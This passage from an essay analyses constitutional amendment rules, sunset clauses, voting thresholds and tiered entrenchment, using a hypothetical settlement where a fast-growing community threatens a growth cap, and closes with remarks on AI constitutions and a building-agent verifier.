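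Voters may also consider what a proposal will lead to later. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models how today's decision affects who will have power tomorrow. For example, a king might prefer sharing power with the middle class to ruling alone. But once the middle class has a share, it will introduce full democracy, which the king likes least. If he cares enough about the future, he will keep absolute power even though both sides would prefer to share it.

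A higher growth cap could run into the same difficulty. Suppose everyone thinks a cap of 12% would be better than 10%, but A, B, C and D fear having no cap at all. The settlement lets two thirds of all its members amend the rules. E will have two thirds of the members after about 38 years under the present cap, or about 31 years with growth of 12%, and could then abolish the cap by itself. The other four might therefore refuse a change they consider fair.

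Refusing would gain them only seven years, because E's share is already growing. They would have more reason to agree to 12% if they could stop E from using its later majority to go further. Entrenchment could therefore make the first amendment easier to pass. But the argument assumes voters can predict what one amendment will lead to, and people who oppose a harmless reform often claim it will lead to something terrible.

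### Do amendment rules matter in practice?

Researchers disagree about whether strict amendment rules reduce the number of amendments. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake et al., 2023) lists six studies that found such an effect and four that did not.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton make the best-known case that amendment rules matter less than culture in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They argue that countries have different "amendment cultures", or shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measure a country's culture by how often it amended its previous constitution, and find that this predicts amendments better than the current rule does. Higher voting thresholds went with slightly more amendments. Countries did amend less when more separate bodies had to approve a change, but this was the only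 feature of the procedure that worked in the expected direction.

The political scientist George Tsebelis criticises this measure in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*. Most of the democracies he studied kept equally strict amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions. A country may therefore have seldom amended its old constitution because of a strict rule that it still has, so the measure could reflect the rule instead of the culture.

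The United States shows how this can happen. By Ginsburg and Melton's measure, it has what *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* calls a "fossilized" amendment culture, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. But the two failed attempts to let Congress levy an import duty show that many Americans wanted to amend the Articles and that the unanimity rule stopped them.

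Tsebelis also objects to Ginsburg and Melton's statistical method. He simulated data in which he knew how strongly the rules affected amendment, then included the past amendment rate in the analysis, as they had. With 100 observations, the estimated effect of the past rate was too large, none of the three rules had a statistically significant effect, and two appeared to work in the wrong direction. The method can therefore hide a real effect, but because he chose the data himself, the simulation can't show that this happened in the original study.

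His own study, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, covers 103 democracies. He measures how strict each country's amendment rule is by combining the majorities it requires, the number of bodies that must agree, and details such as delays and alternative routes. He also separates important amendments from trivial ones. Countries with strict rules have fewer or less important amendments. Countries with loose rules vary more, because people don't always want amendments that the rules would permit.

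The size of the required majority and the number of bodies that must approve an amendment need to be considered together, because founders tend to use one in place of the other. At least a two-thirds majority is required in 89% of countries where only one body must approve an amendment, compared with 52% of those where three must. Bulgaria requires three quarters of a single chamber, while Australia requires simple majorities from several bodies. Someone who compared only the voting thresholds could mistake Australia's rule for an easy one.

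Tarabar and Young tried to measure culture directly in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* They studied up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries and found more amendments in cultures that are more individualistic and more comfortable with uncertainty. Tsebelis doubts that these measures work as expected. For instance, he found that more individualistic democracies collect more income tax, though individualists should presumably dislike taxes.

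Tsebelis's explanation seems more convincing, because a rule can easily prevent amendments without predicting how many amendments people will want. But all these studies measure how often constitutions change, and a takeover may need only one amendment, so they provide little evidence about which threshold would prevent a takeover. None of them covers a country whose electorate changed as quickly as E's would.

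### When the electorate grows

Suppose that every member of the settlement has one vote, and the members of E always vote together. E starts with 10% of the population and grows at 10% a year, while the other four communities grow at 2%. After *t* years, E's share of the votes is:

0.1 × 1.1^*t* / (0.1 × 1.1^*t* + 0.9 × 1.02^*t*)

E's share reaches any given level *q* after this many years:

*t* = ln(9*q* / (1 − *q*)) / ln(1.1 / 1.02)

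If an amendment needs a share *q* of the votes, E can pass one alone once it has at least *q*. It can block amendments much sooner, once it has more than 1 − *q*. Both the example and the arithmetic are illustrative.

| Votes needed for an amendment | E can block amendments after | E can pass amendments alone after |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 29 years | 29 years |
| Two thirds | 20 years | 38 years |
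| Three quarters | 15 years | 44 years |
| Nine tenths | Almost immediately | 58 years |

A higher threshold only delays E, and delaying it for a century would take a threshold of about 99.5%. If a tenth of the members of the other four communities voted with E, it would reach a two-thirds majority after 36 years instead of 38.

A higher threshold delays E's control but brings its veto forward by the same number of years. Under a simple majority, E gains control in year 29. A two-thirds rule delays this until year 38 but lets E block amendments from year 20. From then on, the other four communities can't tighten the cap without E's consent, even if they discover that 10% is dangerously high.

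But the other communities can also abuse their votes. For the first 20 years under a two-thirds rule, they can cut the cap to 1% or zero without any votes from E. Between years 20 and 38, any amendment needs some support from both sides, which is probably what the founders wanted. A three-quarters rule would lengthen this period from about 18 years to 29, and a nine-tenths rule to 58, but any threshold below unanimity would eventually leave E in control.

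The growth cap also protects the voting threshold for every other rule. At the capped rate, E takes 29 years to go from half of the votes to nine tenths. If E abolished the cap and its population doubled every ten days, the same increase would take about a month. E could then change the ban on attack or the right to leave, even if those rules needed a nine-tenths majority. The settlement should make the cap at least as hard to change as the rules it protects, or stop allocating votes by population.

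### Fixing each community's share of the votes

The founders could give E 10% of the votes permanently and divide the other 90% among A, B, C and D. E would then gain no political power by growing. It would also gain none by splitting into eight, as it could if every community had an equal vote, because the eight new communities would share the original 10%. This would prevent the tactic that South Africa's government used when it enlarged the Senate.

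This would disadvantage E's new members. After 38 years, when E has two thirds of the population, a vote in one of the other communities would count 18 times as much as a vote in E. After about 56 years, the ratio would exceed the 67 to 1 ratio between Wyoming and California in the Senate. E's leaders may have chosen to grow, but newly created minds did not choose where to begin their lives. Their arrival would also dilute the votes of E's older members, including those who opposed the growth.

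Permanent founding shares would prevent capture by E, but they would also make capture by the others easier. With 10% of the votes, E could never block an amendment on its own under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule. A, B, C and D could tighten the cap or take away E's remaining votes whenever they liked.

One compromise is to give each community votes in proportion to the square root of its population. If A, B, C and D are equal in size, E would start with about 14% of the votes and reach two thirds after 66 years instead of 38. Its members' votes would lose weight more slowly than under fixed shares. But E would still gain control eventually, and could do so sooner by splitting into smaller communities. Eight equal parts would together have almost three times as many votes as E would undivided.

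A ceiling on each community's share of the votes might work better. Suppose votes follow population, but no community may have more than 40% of them, and an amendment needs two thirds. E would reach the ceiling after about 24 years. It could then block changes that harmed it but could never pass an amendment alone. Its members' votes would still count for less than other people's. After 58 years, when E has nine tenths of the population, a vote elsewhere would count about 13 times as much as one in E, compared with 81 times if the founding shares had stayed fixed.

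The ceiling would fail if E could divide into two communities, each with its own 40%. The rules would have to count the two parts together, and someone would have to decide which communities were really parts of E.

Migration could defeat either fixed shares or a ceiling. The example assumes that nobody moves, but the shared rules protect the right to leave. If an eighth of E's members moved to A after 38 years, they would match A's population and could soon control its votes as well. A could refuse to admit them, since the right to leave one community doesn't include a right to join another. But if every community closed its borders to protect its votes, E's members would have nowhere to go.

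## Can delays and expiry dates replace prohibitions?

A voting threshold measures support at one moment, so a group that wants to change the rules needs its majority only on the day of the vote. In April 2022 an attacker used a majority held for a few seconds to rob Beanstalk, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a digital currency. People who had deposited money in Beanstalk could vote on changes to its code, and a proposal that had been public for a day could take effect immediately if two thirds of the votes supported it. The attacker borrowed enough voting tokens to reach two thirds, passed a proposal that handed over the deposits, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. The loss was roughly $180 million.

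An eternity clause could have stopped this by forbidding anyone to touch the deposits, but a few days' delay might have been enough.

### Waiting after the vote

The simplest delay is a waiting period between the vote and the day the change takes effect. It would not have prevented the vote at Beanstalk, but it would have given other users time to withdraw their money or cancel the proposal. A waiting period can also keep people from voting themselves a quick benefit. For example, the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election.

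Waiting periods also slow down repairs. In September 2021 Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, adopted a change with a bug that let some users claim tens of millions of dollars more than they were owed. Any correction had to go through the same week-long procedure as other changes, so users could keep claiming the excess money after the mistake was public.

A waiting period works best against a majority that will soon disappear. E's majority would lose little by waiting, because its members don't die and their share of the votes rises every year. A waiting period also does little about drift, because a tribunal that reads "attack" more narrowly each decade never holds a vote that would trigger the wait.

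### Sweden's two votes

Double passage is a stronger test, because the majority must still exist when the delay ends. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must approve a constitutional amendment twice in identical words, with an election in between. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that this should leave time for reflection, and lists seven amendments that were awaiting the September 2026 election.

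At least five of the seven soon passed. Karpmyr (2026) reports in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* that three passed on 4 November. All the amendments put to a vote a week later also passed, according to Johansson (2026) in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*. One of this second group gives the government more power in peacetime crises, which critics fear a future government could abuse. Second votes sometimes fail in other countries. In 1999 the Dutch Senate rejected an amendment on referendums at its second reading by a single vote.

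The length of the delay depends on the electoral calendar. An amendment that makes it harder to dismiss Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen first passed in June 2023 and waited more than three years for its second vote. But the package described in the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) passed on 20 May 2026 and again 175 days later, on 11 November.

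That package made abortion a constitutional right. It also let parliament revoke the citizenship of some people with two nationalities and restrict associations that commit serious crimes for gain. UA.News' *Swedish parliament approves constitutional change on dual nationals’ citizenship* reports that the second vote was 292 to 51, with only the Left and Green parties opposed. They probably objected to the other provisions rather than to the right to abortion, but the new parliament could only accept or reject the whole text. So if people notice a flaw during the delay, they have to accept it or start the process again.

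An election is also a poor way to ask voters about an amendment, because they are choosing a government at the same time. Sweden's election had no clear winner, and a caretaker government was still in office when the second votes took place. A third of the Riksdag's members can force a referendum on a pending amendment, but that threshold is hard to reach. In October 2025, a proposal to hold a referendum got 70 votes, and the Riksdag says it needed 117.

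Until now a simple majority has been enough for both votes, so a coalition that won two elections in a row could rewrite the constitution. Much of the protection came from custom. Ruotsi (2025), in *Political Consensus in the Balance*, explains that governments did not pursue constitutional reforms that either of the two largest parties opposed. In 2022 the nationalist Sweden Democrats became the second largest party, so it is no longer clear whose agreement the custom requires.

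One of the amendments of 4 November therefore changes the amendment rule. From April 2027, at least half of all members must support an amendment in the first vote and two thirds of all members in the second, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). The first vote must also generally take place at least four months before the election, a deadline the abortion package would have missed by a week.

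*Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the new rule passed by 284 votes to 61. That majority met the rule's own two-thirds threshold, which is 233 of the 349 members. The Sweden Democrats had objected that the threshold could block urgent reforms, such as bans on criminal organisations and the power to revoke citizenship. Both were in the package that won 292 votes a week later.

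Double passage would probably have delayed Hungary's Fundamental Law without stopping it. If Fidesz and its ally had needed a second two-thirds vote after an election, they would have had to wait until 2014. They then won 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for two thirds, under an electoral law they had written since the previous election. The second vote would have been a real test only if the electoral law had also needed to pass twice. Legislators can also use double passage to abolish the requirement itself, as they did in El Salvador.

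It would not slow E down much either. Under Sweden's new thresholds, E would have the half it needs for the first vote from year 29 and the two thirds it needs for the second from year 38. By then it could already have passed a higher cap in the first vote.

### New York's question every twenty years

Waiting periods and second votes guard against hasty change. But a harmful rule can survive because the politicians who benefit from it never let it come to a vote. Since 1846, New York's constitution has required an automatic vote, roughly every 20 years, on whether to call a constitutional convention.

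| Year of the automatic vote | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1866 | Yes | Voters rejected the convention's work in 1869, apart from a new article on the courts |
| 1886 | Yes | The convention met in 1894, and voters adopted its constitution |
| 1916 | No | |
| 1936 | Yes | The convention met in 1938, and voters approved six of its nine proposals |
| 1957, 1977, 1997, 2017 | No | |

Three of the eight votes led to a convention, and only one of those conventions produced a new constitution. The gap after 1886 lasted eight years because the governor and the legislature could not agree on how to choose the delegates. The 1894 constitution set the timing of the delegates' election and the convention, so holding a convention after a "yes" vote no longer depended on the legislature's cooperation.

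In 2017 about 83% of those who answered the question voted against holding a convention. Trade unions feared losing the constitutional protection of public pensions, and environmental groups feared losing the protection of the state's forests. A convention may reopen every rule, so people who want to correct one mistake have reason to vote against it if they value the protection they already have.

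Thirteen other American states have periodic votes, none of which led to a convention from 1985 to 2024. In Maryland in 2010, about 54% of those who answered the question said yes. But the state's constitution requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so leaving the question blank had the same effect as voting no. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every 20 years, but it depends on the legislature to hold the vote, and the legislature has not done so since 1970.

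An automatic vote would guarantee E only a hearing on the growth cap. In year 20, E would have about a third of the votes, so the other communities could ignore its arguments and keep the cap.

### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause puts more pressure on people to act, because the rule lapses unless they renew it. Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Legislatures have put expiry dates on many ordinary laws, with widely varying results.

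Some laws lapsed as planned. The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, ended on 3 March 1801, the last day of President John Adams's term. The expiry limited the damage, but it also suited the party that passed the act, because its opponents could not use the act against that party after they took office. In 2004 Congress let a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse, although the ban still had many supporters.

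Other temporary laws became permanent. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, then made fourteen of the provisions permanent.

One of the other two provisions, section 215, shows that expiry dates can fail to reveal drift and still help to correct it. It let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court interpreted it to allow the collection of records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the section several times without the public knowing about the programme, which Edward Snowden's leaks exposed in 2013. Because section 215 was due to lapse on 1 June 2015, its defenders could not wait for the public's anger to fade. The section lapsed for a day, and the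 law that replaced it ended the bulk collection.

Renewal dates also give leverage to anyone who can block a renewal. Texas abolishes most state agencies on a fixed schedule unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 the lieutenant governor held up a bill renewing several agencies, including the medical licensing board, to force action on unrelated matters such as which bathrooms transgender people may use. The governor had to call a special session, in which the legislature renewed the agencies but did not pass the bathroom bill. A small community with a blocking vote could use the same tactic whenever the ban on attack came up for renewal.

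Reviews also cost money. About three dozen American states passed sunset laws like Texas's in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended them, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

### Intelsat's temporary constitution

MacAskill thinks expiry dates will matter much more once AI can enforce an agreement forever. His essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) proposes that any major new law or institution should lapse unless its members reauthorize it after some period, such as 20 years. He finds this most compelling where nobody yet knows what the right decision looks like, as with the rights of AIs and the use of resources in space.

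The period could also run in "subjective" time, so that a law would end after a set amount of computation. This makes sense for minds that think much faster than humans, since 20 calendar years might feel to them like many lifetimes. But E would control such a clock. Suppose the growth cap lapsed once E had done as much computing as it would do in 20 years at its founding size. If E grew 10% a year, it would reach that total in less than 12 years, and faster growth would bring the date closer.

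MacAskill's model for a temporary institution is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% of the votes to come from other members. The United States got a quick deal on favourable terms, and in return it agreed to renegotiate later.

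Negotiations for the definitive agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. The United States gave up a great deal. The agreements capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the network, and took management of the system away from an American company. They also made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems. MacAskill argues that the promise of a second negotiation helped bring other countries in.

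This is good evidence that a temporary agreement can attract members and later become fairer. But the interim agreement had no expiry date. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a report on the definitive arrangements by the start of 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. It set a target of 1 January 1970 for the new terms to take effect, but kept the interim terms in force until the new ones replaced them. The new terms took effect three years after the target date, and the United States kept its larger share of the votes until then.

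The United States could therefore have kept its majority by refusing to agree. It probably settled because it wanted its allies to remain members, which the interim agreement could not secure. Any member could leave at three months' notice, and the United States had joined with other countries partly to win friends during the Cold War. A founder that needed partners less might have let the talks run on indefinitely. West Germany's Basic Law was meant to be provisional and is still in force after more than 75 years, though in that case most Germans have been glad to keep it.

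MacAskill has since drafted a treaty for an international project to build AGI, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is an interim arrangement too, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft has no provision for a missed deadline. Amendments need two thirds of the votes, and the United States would have at least 52%, so it could block any revision that reduced its power. If the interim terms continued after the deadline, the United States would gain by stalling. If they lapsed, members would no longer be bound by their promise not to train the most advanced models outside the project, which might suit whichever country was ahead.

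### When short terms become long ones

MacAskill himself gives the strongest reason to distrust temporary arrangements. In "lock-in escape velocity", leaders use a short period of secure power to obtain a longer one. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that entrenchment can deepen over time. A group might first secure only its own power and later fix particular laws or values, or the whole world might commit to a few minimal norms that gradually lead to much more entrenchment. This could happen without anyone planning it, and it could become irreversible years before anyone has the technology to make a constitution permanent.

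MacAskill thinks the same process could also work in our favour. Suppose the country leading in AI invites every other country to a convention, which has one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. A month is too short to settle such questions well, but the delegates might agree on a constitution for one year and renegotiate it then. They could keep extending their deliberation for as long as they needed. A month-long convention is radical, but he thinks it is much more feasible than asking everyone to deliberate for centuries.

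Jacob Watts, in a comment on the essay, points out that the two processes are less alike than they seem. Leaders who want power will still want it at the end of each term, and they will have more means of keeping it. The delegates' motives may change as they deliberate, so it is less clear why they would keep choosing to deliberate. Watts also thinks the example describes a world that is "gradually locked in for larger and larger stretches of time", first for a month and then for a year.

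Part of the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules, because they had a history of keeping Black citizens from voting. Congress first adopted this requirement for five years, then renewed it for five, seven, twenty-five and another twenty-five years. I don't think anyone would call this a power grab, since the requirement protected people whom the states had excluded. But the longer terms weakened Congress's periodic review of the requirement. In 2006 Congress kept a formula that used data from 1972 and earlier to choose the states, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down as out of date.

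So we cannot judge from longer renewals alone whether an arrangement is sliding into lock-in. It matters more whether the people who enforce it grow stronger between renewals. If the leading country's AI improved greatly during the year of MacAskill's temporary constitution, the other delegates would return to the negotiations in a much weaker position. They might then accept ten years on bad terms because they could no longer refuse. MacAskill does not explain what would apply if they did refuse.

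Another commenter, OscarD, worries that people who want fast progress in AI will oppose even a short pause if its advocates say openly that it may turn into a long one. E's members might oppose a "temporary" growth cap for the same reason.

### What applies if renewal fails

Suppose the founders give the 10% cap a term of 20 years and require two thirds of all votes to renew it. Without an expiry date, E could not abolish the cap until year 38, when it would have the necessary two thirds of the votes. With one, E can end the cap in year 20 by withholding its support, because its 33.5% of the votes is just enough to prevent renewal. A stricter renewal threshold would weaken the cap further. If renewal required three quarters of the votes, E could block it from year 15.

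The lapse might also be impossible to reverse. A gap of one day, like the one between the two American surveillance laws, would do little harm. But if E doubled every ten days once the cap had gone, it would equal the other four communities after ten days. After twenty days it would control the settlement, because it would have the two thirds it needed to change every other rule.

Expiry favours the party that a rule restrains. The best-armed community would gain most if the ban on attack lapsed, and the communities' governments would gain power over their members if the right to leave lapsed. An expiry date is much safer for a rule that gives someone a privilege, because the holder then has to persuade the others to renew it. If the United States' extra votes in Intelsat had lapsed in 1970, it would have had good reason to finish the talks on time.

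For the growth cap, the founders could instead require a review in year 20 and keep the cap in force until the members agreed on a replacement. E could then gain nothing by refusing to vote. But the other four could keep the cap by rejecting every proposal. If 10% is a mistake, E would have to put up with it for another 18 years, until it had the votes to remove the cap by itself. By then it would have little reason to accept a moderate increase.

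South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 discouraged both sides from stalling by setting out what would happen if they failed to agree. It stayed in force while an elected assembly wrote its replacement. The assembly had two years to adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. If it failed, a text with only simple majority support could go to a referendum, where it needed 60%. If that failed too, voters would elect a new assembly. Refusing to compromise was therefore risky for both sides, because the minority could end up with a worse text and the majority could lose the referendum. The assembly adopted a text in May 1996, just before the deadline.

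The five communities could also agree in advance on a small change that would happen if the review failed. For example, the cap might rise to 11% instead of staying at 10% or disappearing. E would then reach two thirds of the votes in year 36 instead of year 38. The other four would have a reason to offer E something it wanted more, such as a right for its members to move to other communities. E would still gain a little by refusing to agree, and the others could not lower the cap again without its votes.

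## Can some rules be fixed while others stay open?

An expiry date is fairly safe for a privilege such as the United States' extra votes in Intelsat, but it would be dangerous for the ban on attack. Founders can therefore give different rules different amendment procedures. In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau (2018) call the result a tiered constitution, in which most provisions are fairly easy to amend, while a few need a larger majority, a referendum or the consent of some extra body. An eternity clause is a top tier that nobody may amend.

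Dixon and Landau think tiers of amendment difficulty work better than one medium level for everything. If all amendments are hard, people can't correct small mistakes in a long text, and frustrated politicians may attack the courts or replace the whole constitution. But a temporary majority can rewrite the election rules if all amendments are easy. A medium level leaves some of both problems. A 2022 essay on the law blog Balkinization adds that easy amendment can make politicians less willing to negotiate constitutional compromises, presumably because the other side could undo them later.

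Dixon and Landau expect tiered amendment rules to slow would-be autocrats rather than stop them. They warn that founders often protect the wrong rules or write protections that are easy to evade.

### South Africa's section 74

Section 74 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* requires different majorities for amendments on different subjects. Each of the nine provinces has one vote in a second chamber.

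| What the amendment changes | National Assembly | Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| The founding values in section 1, or the subsection that protects them | 75% | Six |
| The Bill of Rights | Two thirds | Six |
| Provincial boundaries or powers, or the provinces' chamber | Two thirds | Six, and the legislature of any province that the change singles out |
| Anything else | Two thirds | None |

The founding values include a national common voters' roll. Coloured voters lost their place on the common roll in 1956, and the constitution also blocks the method the government used to remove them. It caps the National Assembly at 400 members, and no ordinary law can give a province extra votes.

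In 2004 the African National Congress won 279 of the 400 seats in South Africa's National Assembly and led every provincial government. It could have rewritten the Bill of Rights, which required a two-thirds majority (267 votes), but it was 21 votes short of the 75% (300 votes) required to change the founding values.

A single province has weaker protection than the table suggests. It can veto changes aimed at it, but the subsection that grants this veto is not on the top tier, and the drafters did not doubly entrench it as they did the founding values. Two thirds of the Assembly and six provinces could apparently repeal the subsection and then redraw the province's boundary without its consent.

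### Which tier does a change belong to?

When some constitutional amendments need larger majorities than others, a government short of votes has a reason to claim that its proposal needs only a smaller one. In 2002 South Africa's parliament let some elected representatives change parties without losing their seats. Opponents argued that this damaged multi-party democracy, a founding value of the constitution, which would mean the change needed the support of 75% of the Assembly. The Constitutional Court decided that the change was consistent with the founding values.

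California has had the same kind of dispute. Its voters can put an "amendment" on the ballot by petition, but a "revision", a more fundamental change, first needs two thirds of the legislature. In 2008 about 52% of voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage that had reached the ballot by petition. Opponents said that taking a fundamental right from a minority was a revision. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, six to one, because the ban left the structure of government unchanged.

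In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the federal constitution protects same-sex marriage. As Dixon and Landau point out, this moved the subject from the flexible state constitutions to the federal one, a tier that is extremely hard to amend. The move came through a court ruling, without any constitutional amendment.

Canada has five procedures for amending its constitution. The usual one needs the consent of both houses of parliament and two thirds of the provinces, which must contain at least half of the population. Changes to a few subjects, including the amendment rules themselves, need the consent of every province. In 2013 the federal government, which hoped to set senators' terms without the provinces' consent, asked the Supreme Court which procedures applied to Senate reform. The court replied in 2014 that changing senators' terms needed the consent of seven of the ten provinces,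 and that abolishing the Senate needed the consent of all ten, partly because the Senate has a role in amending the constitution. The government accepted the court's answer and dropped its plans.

Drafters can reduce such disputes by listing the protected articles instead of describing the kind of change that needs more consent. But a list is easy to evade. Suppose raising E's growth cap requires the consent of all five communities, while changing how the tribunal counts people requires only three. E could propose counting all the copies of one mind as a single person, which would leave the 10% figure in place but make it meaningless. A tribunal that looked at effects would recognize this as a change to the cap, but it would also have much more power to decide which reforms need more consent.

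### Counting each community separately

*Concurrent consent* means that each community, or most of them, must separately approve an amendment. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, gave the best-known defence of the idea in *A Disquisition on Government* (1851). He argued that a national majority will exploit the rest of the country unless each major interest has a veto. He most wanted to protect slaveholding. His scheme required South Carolina's consent but not that of the people enslaved there, who were more than half of its population.

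A consent rule can protect communities from each other without protecting the people within them. Requiring a vote of all adult members instead of a government's signature would help, but a community's majority could still vote to stop a minority from leaving.

Concurrent consent also requires someone to decide who belongs to which group. In 2001, Northern Ireland's Assembly could elect its leaders only with separate majorities of unionists and nationalists. That November, David Trimble fell just short among the unionists. Three members of the Alliance party, which belongs to neither side, registered as unionists, and he won a second vote four days later. They did this to save a peace agreement, but people with worse motives could use the same method.

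### The UN Charter and the League Covenant

International organisations are closer to a pluralist settlement than most countries, because their members keep their own laws and armies. Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, two thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment and two thirds of all members must ratify it. Those ratifying must include the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The amendment then binds every member, including those that opposed it.

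The veto has not always blocked changes that permanent members opposed. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members ratified the change within two years. Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN and wanted more seats, and none of the five seems to have wanted the blame for refusing them.

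The enlargement of the UN Security Council did not change the veto. No amendment to the Charter has taken effect since 1973, and the permanent members are still the main victors of 1945. India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat, and neither does any African country. Any of the five permanent members can block an amendment that would change this, and can also block changes to Article 108, which sets the amendment procedure. Founders who give named communities a veto may be entrenching a balance of power that will not last.

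The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, treated dissenters differently. Under Article 26, an amendment needed ratification by every member of the League's Council and a majority of the Assembly's members. A member that rejected the amendment was not bound by it, but it had to leave the League. No state seems to have left in this way.

This rule respects consent but would work badly for the growth cap, because having to leave hurts a weak community more than a strong one. If A, B, C and D lowered the cap to 5%, E could reject the change and leave, and then neither the cap nor the ban on attack would bind it. If E instead persuaded enough of the others to raise the cap, A could reject the new figure and leave, but it would lose the settlement's protection just as its neighbour began to grow faster.

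The League also shows how a strict amendment rule can lead practice to drift from the text. Article 16 required members to impose economic sanctions on any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. In 1921 the Assembly proposed amendments to soften this duty, but they never received enough ratifications. Meanwhile, the Assembly had adopted resolutions on how to interpret the existing article, including one that let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. In practice, members treated sanctions as optional even though the text still made them automatic.

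### Rules that can change in only one direction

Founders might let people strengthen a protection but not weaken it. In the United States, a state constitution may give many rights more protection than the federal one does, but not less. Under Ecuador's 2008 constitution, two thirds of the legislature can pass an ordinary amendment, but restricting rights or changing the amendment procedure requires a constituent assembly. The Constitutional Court decides in advance which route a proposal must take.

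A court's decision can matter more than the rule it applies. In 2014, allies of Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, proposed abolishing presidential term limits. The country's constitutional court accepted that this would not restrict anyone's rights, so the legislature could use the ordinary amendment procedure. It abolished the limits in December 2015, with 100 votes out of 137. Earlier that year, Honduras's judges had reached a similar result by treating a term limit as a violation of the right to stand for office. In both countries, judges presented removing a limit on power as extending rights. Ecuador's voters restored the limit in a 2018 referendum.

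In South Africa, one third of the members of the National Assembly may ask the Constitutional Court to rule on an act, provided they apply within 30 days of the president's signature. This does not guarantee a hearing for the losing side in a vote on a constitutional amendment. An amendment can pass the 400-member Assembly with 267 votes, which leaves 133 members, one fewer than the 134 needed to apply.

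In 2005 South Africa's parliament moved the area of Matatiele from one province to another, and the municipality challenged the transfer in court. The judges struck it down because the legislature of the province losing the area had approved it without holding public hearings. Parliament made the same change in 2007, after proper consultation.

For some rules, nobody could say impartially which direction is safer. Lowering the growth cap gives A, B, C and D more protection and takes freedom from E, while raising it does the opposite. The safer direction can be unclear even for the right to leave, which is meant to protect individuals. If people who left could take a share of the community's property, a few departures might ruin a small community, and under a one-way rule nobody could reverse that mistake.

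Even the ban on attack could become dangerous if people could widen it but never narrow it. A, B, C and D might redefine "attack" to include rapid copying, arguing that it threatens their survival. The tribunal could then authorise force against E for copying that harmed nobody, and E could never get the old definition back.

### Fixed and open parts in AI constitutions

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. A handful of hard constraints forbid actions such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or helping someone seize power illegitimately, however good the arguments for them may seem. Most of the rest describes values for Claude to apply using its judgement, and Anthropic expects to revise it.

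Claude's hard constraints restrict its actions and do not give it goals to pursue, so it can obey all of them at once by refusing to act. A useful test for a settlement's fixed rules is whether a community can likewise obey them all by not acting. A community can always refrain from attacking anyone and from stopping anyone from leaving, but duties to keep the peace and to rescue people who want to leave might conflict.

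But the constraints are fixed only for Claude. Anthropic can rewrite any of them, and the document sets no stricter procedure for changing a hard constraint than for changing the rest. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) object instead that the document's values are now so closely connected that outsiders can't easily adopt or revise one part alone, and that it relies on Anthropic's own arguments where the 2023 version cited sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

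*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a model that suggests why most of an AI system's values should stay open. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that estimates the person's values from the past and pulls the person back towards that estimate. The values that suit current conditions gradually change, and people can't keep up if the pull is strong and doesn't adapt. The model assumes that one set of values is best for each group at any time, so it can't settle disputes between communities about what is best.

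In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) treats the difficulty of amending each rule as a design choice. The paper is a research agenda for buildings in which AI agents represent tenants, owners and electricity companies. In its main example, the everyday temperature limit is 26°C, which the tenants' agent may raise by one degree if it records its consent. An entrenched limit of 28°C protects people who have no part in the negotiation, and changing it requires notice, a human's approval and the consent of every class of party.

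One afternoon the grid operator asks the building to use less power. The building's agent proposes to cut its cooling, and a separate program, the verifier, predicts that the hottest rooms would reach 27.5°C. Its predictions may be off by up to a degree, so it uses 28.5°C and blocks the plan. The agent then proposes a smaller cut, with extra cooling beforehand. The verifier now predicts 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the plan goes ahead.

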